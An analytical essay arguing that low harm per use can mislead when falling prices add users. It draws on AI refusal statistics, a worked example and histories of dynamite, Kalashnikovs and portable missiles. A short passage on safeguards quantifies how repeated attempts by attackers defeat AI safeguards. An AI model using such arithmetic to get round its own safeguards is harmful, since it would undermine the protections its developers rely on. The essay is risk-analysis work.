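# Falling cost, new users and the limits of per-use safety arguments for AI

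## What is a per-use safety argument, and when does it fail?

A per-use safety argument claims that a technology is safe because the expected harm of one use is low. A use can be a shot, a flight hour, a mile of driving or a chatbot prompt. Expected harm is the average harm over many uses, with harmless ones counted as zero. Engineers, armies, regulators and AI companies reason this way, with some justification. Testers can repeat a single use in a laboratory or on a firing range, but total harm depends on how many people adopt the technology and what they use it for, which nobody knows at release.

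A low risk per use does not by itself mean that total harm will be low. If a technology becomes cheaper to use, more people use it, including some the testers did not consider, in settings the testers did not examine. The risk estimate can be correct for the first users and still be a poor guide to total harm.

An air force that replaces unguided bombs with guided ones can argue that each strike now kills fewer bystanders. Inventors and armies have defended several new weapons as humane on similar grounds. Suppose the average falls from four bystanders killed per strike to one. If the air force flies 100 strikes either way, 300 fewer bystanders die. But if commanders order 1,000 strikes because each one has become cheap and easy to justify, bystander deaths rise from 400 to 1,000. Commanders may also start to hit targets in crowded streets that they would once have left alone, and an average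 based on strikes in open country doesn't apply there.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". It estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of the people who use it in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The news site The Decoder applied the second rate to roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 1.2 million people a week. ChatGPT need not have caused their distress, since any population that large includes many people in crisis, and most of the replies they got may have been good. The 1.2 million are people exposed to a possible bad reply, and the number harmed is unknown. OpenAI also retrained the model to respond better, so its case did not rest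 on rarity alone. But a reader who sees only the rate of one in 2,000 messages will form a very different picture from one who sees 1.2 million people a week, even though the two figures describe closely related facts.

### Basic terms

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a weapon or an AI system. The EU's AI Act defines the word more narrowly, as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The wider meaning suits a study of falling prices better, because many of the new users that low prices attract are private individuals.

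Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to others. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give a simple model of diffusion for AI training. In it, an AI system's performance depends on how much money its developer spends on computing power, and the same sum buys more performance each year as chips and algorithms improve. They call this the performance effect. A given level of performance also costs less each year, so more organisations can reach it, which they call the access effect. The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead even while older abilities spread to everyone else.

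A model is trained once, and the cost of training limits how many organisations can build a model of a given strength. After that, most users care about the inference price, which is what it costs to run the trained model on a task and limits how often they can use it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, sets a price of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, where a token is a fragment of text, usually a word or part of one. At those rates, a job in which the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 costs $1.20. The price is lower than the previous version's, a small part of a long decline.

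Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account rules that a developer places around a model. For example, when Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5, it diverted queries on some topics to a less capable model. It reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some harmless ones. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

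An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Late last year such models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by Yoshua Bengio. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer who releases parameters cannot take them back. The company behind a closed model can count its uses, watch for abuse and shut accounts, but a developer can do none of this once other people run its model on their own machines. Both the number of uses and the harm of each therefore become hard to estimate.

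### From harm per use to total harm

Total harm is a sum. Divide all uses of a technology into cells, one for each combination of user type *u* and setting *s*. Write *n(u,s)* for the number of uses in a cell and *h(u,s)* for the expected harm of one use there. Then

total harm *H* = Σ *n(u,s)* × *h(u,s)*, summed over every combination of *u* and *s*.

A person who makes a per-use safety argument quotes a single *h*, usually an average over the cells that somebody has tested. The AI Act's general definition of risk has a similar gap. It combines the probability of harm with its severity and contains no count of uses. (The Act does bring in numbers elsewhere, when it defines "systemic risk" partly by the reach of a model.)

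To see what a fall in price does, write *N* for the total number of uses and *w(u,s)* for the share of them that falls in each cell. The sum becomes

*H* = *N* × Σ *w(u,s)* × *h(u,s)*.

Everything to the right of *N* is the average harm per use. If only *N* grows, total harm grows in proportion, which is called the volume effect. If only the shares shift, the average rises or falls and total harm changes with it, which is called the composition effect. *h* can also change within a cell, when the tool becomes safer or more dangerous for a given person in a given place. Developers have most control over *h*, and it is the quantity they usually report.

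Risk analysts already use versions of this calculation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the yearly risk of an attack from four factors: the number of people or groups who attempt it, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The first two multiply to give *n* and the last two to give *h*. They ask their experts to consider separately scale (more attackers or more attempts) and access (less sophisticated attackers who would otherwise have stayed away). In the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), they ran nine such models of cyberattacks. AI raised the estimated total risk in seven of them, and no single factor explained the rise. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which are largely expert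 guesses. But if the pattern is even roughly right, a test that measures only how often an attack succeeds will miss a good part of what AI changes.

Choosing the cells takes judgement. Murray and colleagues sort cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, count 560 combinations, and discard the implausible ones. They note, for example, that amateurs do not typically attack well-guarded military targets. That is a sensible description of the past, but a cheap and capable tool can make it wrong, which is partly why they add some novel scenarios.

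*h* can differ a lot between cells, even when the AI system gives the same answer. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators score an answer on a seven-point scale for the likelihood that it harms the particular person who receives it. Advice to take on a large debt scores at the top of the scale if the person has no income, but it would do little damage to someone with savings. Nobody in this example means any harm, so a composition effect can occur without malicious users if the new users are more vulnerable than the earlier ones.

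A model's safety also depends on the setting in which it is used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, reports how often the model gave no help with the harm when sent harmful requests in seven languages. The share was 99.53% on claude.ai, the consumer site, where standing safety instructions accompany every conversation, and 94.67% on the programming interface without such instructions. The same model therefore failed about eleven times as often on the programming interface (5.33% against 0.47%). These rates are not estimates of real harm, because Anthropic switched off the extra safeguards it applies in production and graded strictly. Many replies on illegal drugs, for example, failed because they included practical detail, even though they discouraged drug use.

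Both rates also apply only when somebody has made a harmful request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats a test score as a conditional probability, which an analyst must combine with data on how common each kind of request is. A 1% failure rate produces far fewer failures on a rare kind of request than on a common one. To illustrate with Anthropic's measured rates and invented shares of harmful prompts, suppose that one prompt in 1,000 on the consumer site is harmful. A million prompts then produce about 5 failures. If the harmful share rises to one in 100 and the users sending those prompts move to the bare interface, a million prompts produce about 533 failures, even though the published rates have not changed.

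### A worked example

A simple example shows both effects. A hypothetical tool has two kinds of user. Careful users cause one serious injury in every 10,000 uses, and reckless users cause 100. At first the tool is expensive, and careful users account for 99% of uses. Then the price falls and use grows tenfold, while the maker improves the tool in a way that halves the injury rate for both kinds of user.

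| | Uses before | Harm per 10,000 uses | Total harm | Uses after | Harm per 10,000 uses | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users | 9,900 | 1 | 0.99 | 90,000 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Reckless users | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 100,000 | 5.45 | 54.5 |

The rate of harm per use halved within each group, but the average across all uses rose 2.7 times, from 1.99 to 5.45 per 10,000. Total harm rose 27 times. The rise in the average despite the fall in each group is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group can reverse in the combined data if the groups' relative sizes change.

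The 27-fold rise in harm is the product of three factors. Use grew from 10,000 to 100,000, so the volume effect multiplies harm by 10. The reckless share of uses grew from 1% to 10%. At the original rates, this change alone raises average harm from 1.99 to 10.9 per 10,000, so the composition effect multiplies harm by about 5.5. The safer design halves harm, so the combined effect is 10 × 5.5 × 0.5, or about 27.

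The rise can also be split by addition. With the safer tool, ten times the uses and the old mix of users, total harm would have been 9.95 units. The other 44.55 units come from the change in who was using the tool. Taking these steps in a different order would give different amounts. The order doesn't affect the factors here because the tool improved by the same proportion for both groups, but it would if the improvement had helped careful users more than reckless ones, as a safety catch that people can disable might.

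A maker who tested the tool before the price fell would have had little warning. Reckless users already caused half the harm, but they accounted for only one use in a hundred. A trial of 1,000 uses would include about ten of theirs. The expected harm for the whole trial would be 0.2 units, so it would most likely end with no injury.

### Who enters when the price falls

The example simply assumed that reckless use would grow faster than careful use. Whether that happens depends on who was staying out, and why.

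A person has reason to use a tool when the value of the use to them exceeds its price plus the penalty they expect. That is, *v* > *p* + *qF*, where *v* is the value, *p* the price, *q* the chance of punishment and *F* how bad the punishment would be for that person. For lawful uses, *qF* is zero. The idea comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources, and that offenders differ from everyone else in what they stand to gain and lose, not necessarily in their basic motivation. If the price falls, the new users are the people for whom *v* − *qF* lies between the new price and the old.

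Suppose a use costs $50, and a fraudster could make $30 from it but faces a 1% chance of a $1,000 fine. The expected penalty is $10, so the use is worth $20 to the fraudster, who won't pay $50 but will pay $15. A second fraudster, who faces a 10% chance of the same fine, has an expected penalty of $100 and wouldn't use the tool even if it were free. A foreign intelligence service that values the use at $10,000 already pays the $50. All three are dangerous, but cutting the price to $15 changes only the first fraudster's decision.

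So newcomers are more dangerous than existing users only if price had been keeping dangerous people out. If they lacked the skill to use the tool, a lower price doesn't help them, and *v* stays low. If the law deterred them, the expected penalty is large enough that a change in price makes little difference. A lower price also doesn't make harmless people want to hurt anyone. In each of these cases, a price cut mostly brings in ordinary users, and the average harm per use may fall. If the reckless users in the worked example had been determined enough to pay the old price, all 90,000 new uses would come from careful people. Average harm would then drop from 1.99 to 1.10 per 10,000 uses, even with no improvement in the tool. Total harm would still rise to 10.99, which is 5.5 times the starting level, compared with 27 times in the original example.

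AI complicates this because a cheaper model often arrives together with a more capable one, through the performance effect, and the more capable model may carry out the difficult steps for the user. With a rifle or a bag of explosive, price and skill are largely separate obstacles, since a cheaper rifle is no easier to aim, but a single AI release can both lower *p* and raise *v* for unskilled people. Developers can also restrict access regardless of price. Anthropic requires organisations to apply for Mythos, so a price cut does not help those it rejects.

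### The break-even condition

Total harm stays level only if average harm per use falls by the same factor as uses rise. If uses rise tenfold with the mix unchanged, harm per use must fall tenfold. If the tool becomes only five times safer per use, total harm doubles.

If people keep spending the same total amount as the price per use falls, the number of uses rises in proportion. Harm per use then has to fall at least as fast as the price to keep total harm from rising, which means harm per dollar spent must not go up. If people spend more in total as the price falls, as they have with many technologies, harm per use has to fall even faster.

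Real safety improvements can be checked against the condition. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 retraining cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%. That leaves 35% of the old rate, so the total number of unsatisfactory replies would return to its former level if the number of such conversations grew to about 2.9 times what it was. OpenAI warned that its estimates of how common these conversations are may change as its users' behaviour changes. A cut of 65% is large by the standards of most safety engineering, but rapid growth in a product's audience could still cancel it in a few years.

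When the mix of users shifts as well, a tool must improve much more to keep total harm from rising. The tool in the worked example became twice as safe, but it would have had to become 55 times as safe for everybody to hold total harm at 1.99, because the changes in volume and composition together multiply harm by 55. Keeping reckless people out would have been more promising. If they had continued to make only 100 uses, total harm with the improved tool would have been 5.0, slightly less than the 5.45 that would have resulted from making the design another ten times safer.

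All of this treats *h* as fixed for a given user and setting, but it may also depend on how many others are using the tool. Becker thought it plausible that each additional offence does more damage than the last. In that case, ten times the use causes more than ten times the harm. For example, a bank that can refund ten fraud victims might have to close if there were ten thousand in one day. Harm per use can also fall as use grows, as when people who receive many scam messages learn to delete them.

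### How rare disasters accumulate

For some technologies the worry is a single catastrophe, and people ask how likely it is to happen at all. If each use carries a chance *p* of disaster and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one disaster is 0.1% after 1,000 uses, 63% after a million and 95% after three million. The risk from each use stays the same, and the person making it is right to call it tiny, but a government responsible for everyone who might be hurt should plan on a disaster happening.

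Safeguards become less effective in the same way when one person can try repeatedly. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers get past the safeguards of AI models about half the time if they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed just under 7% of the time. A developer could then truthfully say that the safeguard stops 93% of attacks, even though an attacker with 50 attempts would beat it 97% of the time. Attempts are not really independent, since attackers learn from failures and some requests may never succeed, so the 97% figure is only indicative. It is still clear enough that more attempts help the attacker, and a lower inference price makes more attempts affordable.

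Independence also matters because copies of an AI model share the same parameters and therefore the same faults. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a model has a flaw that causes a disaster in every use. Over a million uses, the expected number of disasters is one, the same as if each use carried an independent one-in-a-million risk. But because the failures are correlated, the chance of any disaster is much lower, at one in a million, and if the flaw exists there are a million disasters. Someone who looks only at the expected harm per use, or at a clean record of past uses, cannot tell the two cases apart.

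### When the argument is sound

Per-use arguments are often sound. They mainly need either a harm rate measured among the users and settings the technology will actually reach, or a technology whose harm hardly varies between them. A smoke alarm fails as often in a careless household as in a careful one, so its maker can let the price fall without worrying much about who buys it. If a tool's effects depend on the user's intentions, its maker has to show either that new users resemble existing ones or that something other than price keeps the dangerous ones out.

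The argument must also account for the number of uses, because a failure rate that is acceptable at some number becomes unacceptable at some larger one. A careful advocate states which numbers of uses are acceptable. If disasters are possible, the advocate also states how many to expect at the largest volume anyone foresees, and whether the uses could all fail together.

The effect of new uses on total harm also depends on what they replace. If every mile in a self-driving car replaces a mile driven by a more dangerous human, more use means less harm. But if cheap rides lead people to travel three times as far, a car that is twice as safe per mile leaves total injuries 50% higher. The extra travel may still be worth it. Becker measured the damage from an activity as its harm minus the gain to those who engage in it, so a rise in total harm does not prove that a technology does more harm than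 good. However, someone still has to justify the larger total by weighing it against the benefits of the same uses.

Commercial aviation comes close to meeting all these requirements. Murray and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would take 20 years to fly a billion hours, so the limit is strict enough for that volume. Lower fares bring in millions of passengers with no training, but pilots still have to hold a licence.

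## How did explosives, rifles and portable missiles reach insurgents and criminals?

A lower price brings in dangerous users only if price had kept them out. Dynamite, the Kalashnikov rifle and the shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile all reached non-state armed groups (insurgents, terrorists, militias and criminal organisations), but price mattered less than one might expect. Bombers could get dynamite because mines and railways used it. Governments built Kalashnikovs by the million and gave many away, and the rifles then changed hands for decades. Missiles came mostly from army depots and friendly governments, and they never became common.

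### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel invented dynamite to give industry an explosive more powerful than gunpowder and safer than nitroglycerine. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of international security, describes in *Power to the People* (2020) how it reached bombers. She separates closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which states keep to themselves, from open ones, which anyone can buy, adapt and put to new uses. Dynamite was open almost from the start. According to Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-14*, a set of reviews of the book with Cronin's reply, Nobel patented his product and built factories around the world to keep control of it. But imitators moved quickly, and Cronin counts as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to restrict dynamite, even after a wave of accidents and attacks, because mines and railways relied on it.

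Armies had little use for dynamite because they wanted explosives for long-range artillery, and it was too violent and unstable for that. So revolutionaries, not soldiers, worked out how to use it in small bombs that one person could carry. In 1881 the Russian group Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will") killed Tsar Alexander II with such a bomb. Hammes (2020) points out in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* that these attacks kept surprising the authorities because their own experts had never built weapons of this kind. A quarry inspector who measured accidents per blast would have had no reason to think of them either.

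Cronin collected 1,291 reported bombings and found that the vast majority were within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. Hammes concludes that attacks followed the spread of production. He may well be right, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The area within 150 miles of a single factory is about 70,000 square miles, more than England and Wales together, so a modest number of factories would cover most of industrial Europe. Manufacturers also had reason to build near mines, railways and cities, where there were more labour disputes and more officials to attack. A better test is whether bombings rose in a region after a factory opened there.

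Cronin also writes that regulation helped to reduce dynamite bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The United States did not regulate, and by her account bombings continued there until the country dealt with the social grievances behind them. In 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed 30 people and wounded more than 300. Hammes reports 216 American bombings by anarchists and trade unionists between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. He also mentions a newspaper report of roughly one bombing a month in Chicago alone by 1908. Unless that year was exceptional, people other than anarchists and trade unionists were setting off many of Chicago's bombs.

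Europe and America differed in policing as well as in explosives laws. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, emphasises careful police intelligence, cooperation between national police forces and more professional protection for monarchs and heads of state. He finds that heavy-handed repression made anarchist terrorism worse. Explosives laws and policing could both have mattered, since licensing makes explosives harder to buy and also gives detectives records to follow. But a comparison of two continents cannot show how much each contributed.

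Cronin lists ten traits that non-state groups look for in a new weapon, one of which is low cost. The weapon should also be accessible, simple to use, easy to transport, easy to hide, effective and useful in many situations. It should work with other technologies that magnify its effects, have symbolic power and lend itself to unexpected uses.

Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers in the discussion by Law and colleagues, objects that almost all of these traits also make a technology good for ordinary people. The list therefore does little to help a regulator decide what to restrict. Avant also asks why the book concentrates on dynamite and the Kalashnikov. Cronin replies that she set out to explain two standout cases, and that she did examine why explosives such as guncotton and gelignite failed to catch on in the same way. Her method suits that purpose, but she chose her main cases knowing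 that armed groups had acquired them, so we can't use them to estimate how often a cheap, accessible technology reaches such groups.

### The Kalashnikov

The Soviet Union adopted the Kalashnikov rifle, the AK-47, in the late 1940s and kept it secret. It armed North Korea during the Korean War but did not send the new rifle. In 1956 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a Hungarian insurgent holding one. Under Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet government began using the rifle to win allies and as a kind of currency, since the rouble had no value abroad. Within a few years factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were producing it. Yugoslavia worked out how to make its own without Soviet help.

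Kalashnikov-type rifles were easy to copy, partly because no copyright prevented it, according to *What Price the Kalashnikov?*, a 2007 Small Arms Survey chapter by the economist Phillip Killicoat. It puts their number at 50 to 100 million, out of about 875 million firearms worldwide. Small workshops make them too. In Pakistan's tribal areas, researchers for the Small Arms Survey's *Price Watch* asked dealers for prices every month from February 2011 to September 2012. A locally made replica cost $148 on average, and a factory-made rifle of the same type cost $1,205.

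Most armed groups could get weapons without making them. The Soviet Union gave large numbers of rifles to friendly governments and rebels, and other states secretly armed the opponents of their rivals. Armies also lost rifles when soldiers sold them, rebels captured them or crowds looted weapons stores, as in Albania in 1997. The superpowers armed their allies during the Cold War, but those allies regularly resold the weapons to buyers of any political allegiance. A Kalashnikov can last up to 50 years, so the same rifle can be resold and used in several wars.

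#### What the rifles cost

Killicoat gathered prices that non-government buyers paid or were quoted between 1986 and 2005. More than half came from a Norwegian archive of documents on the illicit arms trade, and most of the rest came from field reports, an American government agency and an investigative journalist. The dataset has 326 observations from 115 countries, each giving the price in one country during one five-year period.

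| Region | Observations | Lowest price | Average price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 80 | $12 | $156 | $500 |
| Former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | 55 | $50 | $303 | $1,200 |
| Americas | 47 | $25 | $520 | $2,400 |
| Asia | 81 | $40 | $631 | $6,000 |
| Middle East | 29 | $150 | $869 | $3,000 |
| Western Europe | 34 | $225 | $927 | $1,500 |

The data are rough. Journalists may have favoured striking prices, and 92% of the rifles were second-hand and in unknown condition. Prices reported for the same country and period differed by less than 30% on average, which is reassuring, but only 22 cases had several reports to compare. Some pairs of countries, such as India and Bangladesh or Brunei and Singapore, have identical prices in every period, so the 326 observations may not all be independent. *Price Watch* later found that the label "Kalashnikov" covers models with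 very different prices. In Lebanon, a short version associated with Osama bin Laden sold for $4,073, compared with $1,606 for the common type.

The rifle's average world price was $402 in 1986–90, $393 in 1991–95, $538 in 1996–2000 and $495 in 2001–05. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by a little over half between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, so the real price fell by about a fifth. The sample also grew from 45 countries to 100 and came to include expensive ones in Western Europe. Among the 42 countries with a price in every period, the average rose from $403 to $460, and most of that rise came from Jordan, where the price tripled. On any of these measures, the world price changed far too little to explain how so many armed groups got the rifle.

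In the African group, by contrast, the average price across the 17 countries with data for all four periods fell from $226 to $172, then $129, then $107. In Uganda, a rifle that had cost $500 cost $86 by the last period. By 2001–05 a rifle cost $30 in Angola or Mozambique, while a replica cost about $40 to make in China and a Russian exporter charged about $180 each for orders of a thousand or more. Factories don't sell new rifles below production cost for long, so the $30 rifles were almost certainly old ones left over from earlier wars. Cheaper manufacturing is therefore an unlikely reason for the fall in prices. The Kalashnikov spread more because of accumulated stock, and the ease of moving it, than because of any fall in its list price.

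#### What moved the price

Killicoat then tested which features of a country were linked to rifle prices. Rifles were cheaper where past civil wars had killed more people relative to the population, a stand-in for the number of weapons left behind. They were also cheaper where neighbouring states spent more on their armies, which fits the idea that weapons leak across borders. Measures of the motive to buy a rifle, such as the murder rate and the share of young men in the population, had no clear effect. Killicoat attributes this to poor measures rather than concluding that motive is unimportant.

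Prices were higher in countries with effective governments, as measured by a World Bank index of bureaucratic competence. Killicoat argues that officials who enforce the law make it harder and more costly to trade weapons illegally. However, the index covers government in general and doesn't measure gun laws specifically. Law and order, measured separately, had a weaker effect on prices than expected, perhaps because households buy guns for protection where the police are useless, which pushes prices up in badly governed places too.

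The evidence on borders is less direct. Nobody had data on how easily smugglers could cross each country's borders, so Killicoat compared African countries, which have more neighbours and a reputation for weak border controls, with the rest. After allowing for income, regulation and past wars, a rifle was about $200 cheaper in Africa. Porous borders are a plausible reason, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of other differences between Africa and the rest of the world. All the factors together explained less than a fifth of the variation in prices.

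*Weaponomics* (Killicoat, 2007) finds that, after controlling for other factors, rifle prices were not significantly lower in 1991–95 than in other periods. This casts doubt on the common belief that the collapse of the Soviet Union flooded the world with cheap rifles. The collapse may have changed less than it seemed to if allies had already been reselling Soviet weapons. The test is weak, though, because the data include only one period before the collapse, with 45 observations.

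Killicoat also looked for a worldwide fall in prices. *Weak States and Loose Arms* (Chávez and Swed, 2022) describes looters and traffickers moving hundreds of thousands of tons of Soviet arms into places such as Chechnya, Georgia and Tajikistan. A local glut like this could do great damage without changing the world average price much. Killicoat's results are consistent with local gluts, because prices rose with distance from Moscow.

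Prices can also rise while more people are arming themselves. In Iraq a Kalashnikov cost $80 to $150 before the invasion of 2003 and $50 to $80 just after it, when people were selling looted stock. By 2006 it cost $400 to $800, because Iraqis wanted rifles for protection, crime and war all at once. In Lebanon, the price of ammunition rose and fell with the number of people dying in neighbouring Syria. A high price may mean that weapons are scarce, or it may mean that buyers expect a war. (Killicoat also links cheaper rifles to a higher risk of civil war, which is a separate question from how they spread.)

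### Shoulder-fired missiles

Man-portable air-defence systems (MANPADS) are anti-aircraft missiles that one person can carry and fire from the shoulder. Armies have used them since the 1960s to protect troops from aircraft. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, describes them as low in cost, light and compact, and says these qualities also attract terrorists and insurgents. Some fit in the boot of a car, according to *The Interagency MANPADS Task Force*, a US government guide. MANPADS have most of the traits on Cronin's list.

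The Small Arms Survey's *Armed Groups and Guided Light Weapons* (2014) counts 72 armed groups that had held portable missiles since 1998, 50 of which were still active. Most had the Strela-2, a Soviet design from the 1960s. *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation* (Zeigler, Hou and colleagues, 2019) lists 57 groups that definitely or probably had portable missiles. Some groups looted government depots, especially in Libya and Syria. Others captured missiles in battle or received them from a state, as the Lebanese movement Hezbollah did from Iran and Syria.

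Yet the missiles have killed relatively few civilians. Zeigler and colleagues report that they have hit more than 60 civilian aircraft since 1975, killing more than 1,000 people, and that nobody tried to shoot one down between 2007 and their report in 2019. The Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance* counts more than 50 attacks, about thirty of them fatal, and almost 1,000 deaths. AVweb's *State Department Warns Of Missile Threat* gives an older State Department count of 40 aircraft hit, 28 crashes and more than 800 deaths. All of these totals work out to one or two aircraft a year. For comparison, Cronin cites a 2006 estimate that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year. Even if that estimate is several times too high, Kalashnikovs kill far more people than the missiles do.

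In the terms used earlier, the missile has a very high *h* and a very low *n*. By the State Department's figures, 70% of the aircraft that missiles hit went on to crash, so anyone who judged these weapons by harm per use would rank them far above the rifle. (None of these counts includes military aircraft, which armed groups attack more willingly. In 1986 Afghan fighters brought down three Soviet helicopters with four American Stinger missiles.)

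#### What kept the number of attacks low

Governments guard missiles more closely than rifles and have tried to recover those they lose. After its experience with Stingers in Afghanistan, the United States declined to send such missiles to Syrian rebels, according to iHLS's *Missile Threats Against Civil Aviation*, an article on a security trade site. Governments have also bought or taken over missiles from collapsing states. A buy-back removes weapons that somebody might otherwise fire, but it also gives anyone who can steal more missiles a buyer.

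These efforts did not stop missiles from spreading. The Small Arms Survey added 15 groups to its list between March 2013 and December 2014, and concluded that the weapons remained in wide circulation despite programmes to secure, collect and destroy them. The collapse of one state can undo years of such work. After Libya's collapse, armed groups still held thousands of its missiles in 2014. Controls may have kept the total lower than it would otherwise have been, but the number of groups with missiles is not evidence that they did.

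Age has probably helped limit the number of working missiles. Many of those that Syrian rebels held were old or may no longer have worked, according to the news site Swissinfo. A rifle can fire thousands of rounds over several decades, but a missile deteriorates in storage and can be fired only once, so missile stocks don't build up as rifle stocks do. However, a group whose missiles no longer work has a reason to look for new ones. The War Zone's *Illicit Trade Of Chinese Shoulder-Fired Surface-To-Air Missiles Increasing* reports 49 cases since 2011 of advanced Chinese designs in the possession of, or on the way to, at least 17 armed groups. In 2024 Al-Monitor reported that armed groups in the Middle East and North Africa were still acquiring both old and advanced models.

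Portable missiles also have a limited range, about 3,000 metres for the Strela-2 and about 6,000 for the much newer Igla-S, so they endanger airliners mainly during climb or descent near an airport. Rigual (2013) notes in *Armed groups' holdings of guided light weapons* that few groups have the vehicle-mounted systems that can reach an airliner at cruising altitude.

Finally, few of the groups that had missiles wanted to shoot down airliners in peaceful countries. Most attacks on civilian aircraft took place during civil wars, 64% of them in Africa, and most date from the 1980s and 1990s. Zeigler and colleagues link them to Cold War rivalry and the conflicts that followed it. If they are right, the attacks became rarer largely because those wars ended, and missile controls explain only part of the decline. The stock of missiles still exists, so a new war near a busy airport could bring the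 attacks back.

### What "cheap" has to include

The earlier condition for using a tool, *v* > *p* + *qF*, counted only the price and the expected penalty as costs. For a weapon, the user must also learn to operate it and keep it working. If *t* is the cost of training and *m* the cost of upkeep, the condition becomes

*v* > *p* + *t* + *m* + *qF*.

A weapon that is easy to hide lowers *q*, the chance of punishment, because police and border guards are less likely to find it.

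Upkeep includes ammunition, which sets the price of each further use. In Somalia in 2011 and 2012, a common Kalashnikov cost $731 and a cartridge about 60 cents. After about 1,200 shots, an owner would have spent as much on ammunition as on the rifle. A fighter who gets a free rifle from a foreign government still has to obtain cartridges.

Training and legal risk do not neatly separate the missile from the rifle. Chávez and Swed note that soldiers can learn to use the Javelin, a portable anti-tank missile, in less than an hour, so *t* can be small even for an advanced weapon. Smugglers can hide either kind of weapon in a vehicle. The missile costs an armed group more mainly because it is scarce, has a short life and attracts government attention.

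Legal risk also raises the price, because sellers who might go to prison charge more. The rifle that cost about $40 to make in China sold for $1,500 in Britain in 2001–05 and, a few years earlier, for $6,000 in Japan. Much of that difference is probably the cost of evading the law. An analyst who starts from a street price should therefore add only the buyer's risk, since *p* already includes the seller's.

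The Taliban's victory in 2021 gave them American helicopters and attack aircraft at no cost, along with a share of more than 650,000 small arms and light weapons. Chávez and Swed think the Taliban probably lacked the ability to train crews for the aircraft and maintain them. The small arms needed almost no training and few spare parts, and traffickers could carry them over the border a few at a time. Although *p* was zero for both kinds of weapon, only the small arms were easy enough to use, maintain and move to spread through the region.

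## Did easier access to guns cause more violence?

Violent places often have a lot of guns, but the guns may be there because of the violence. People who expect a war buy weapons, and armies and rebels already fighting buy many more. *Transmission of Violence through Arms Trade Networks* (2021) puts the legal small-arms imports of all countries except the United States at $31.7 billion between 1992 and 2013. Places with civil wars accounted for $8 billion of that. The figure could be so high because guns help start wars or because wars increase demand for guns. A weak government could also cause both, since police who can't stop smugglers may not be able to stop rebels either.

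Comparing gun prices with wars can mislead in either direction. Buyers who expect a war can push prices up before it starts, so expensive guns will seem to go with war. A past war leaves behind both cheap rifles and grievances, so cheap guns will seem to cause the next war even if the grievances are responsible.

To separate cause from effect, researchers look for a natural experiment, an event that changes access to guns in some places and not others for reasons unrelated to local violence. The closest example is the Mexican border after 2004. Killicoat's comparison of countries and the research on Libya's looted arsenals cover wider areas but have weaker designs.

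### Rifle prices and civil war

Killicoat's Small Arms Survey chapter adds the price of a Kalashnikov to a statistical model of civil war by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler. Their model predicts a country's risk of civil war in each five-year period from factors such as income, economic growth and natural resources that rebels can loot. After allowing for these factors, Killicoat found that countries with cheaper rifles were more likely to enter a civil war. If the average world price rose by 10%, the estimated risk would fall by about 0.5%.

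Killicoat doesn't specify whether this means 0.5% of the existing risk or half a percentage point. Wars began in about 6% of the observations, so the first would lower the risk to 5.97% and the second to 5.5%. The first reading is much more likely, because a footnote equates the effect with that of a 0.5% rise in income per head. Incomes in the data grew by about 1.4% a year on average. If the estimate were in percentage points, an average year of growth would cut the risk of war by 1.4 points, or almost a quarter, which is hard to believe.

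The effect is therefore small. If the same proportion holds for larger changes, halving the price of a rifle raises the risk from 6% to about 6.2%. Rifle prices in Africa roughly halved between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, so on this estimate cheaper rifles explain very little of the continent's civil wars. The true effect could be larger, since random errors in price data tend to shrink the estimate.

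The data have other problems, many of which Killicoat lists. Within a five-year period, the price for one country may come from 1991 and the price for another from 1995. The data include more prices for countries that had been at war, or were near a war, than for peaceful ones. They don't separate legal sales from illicit ones, or purchases by militias from purchases by individuals. Using all ten of Collier and Hoeffler's main factors would have left only 106 observations, so Killicoat used a shorter list, which makes it more likely that some omitted factor explains both cheap rifles and war.

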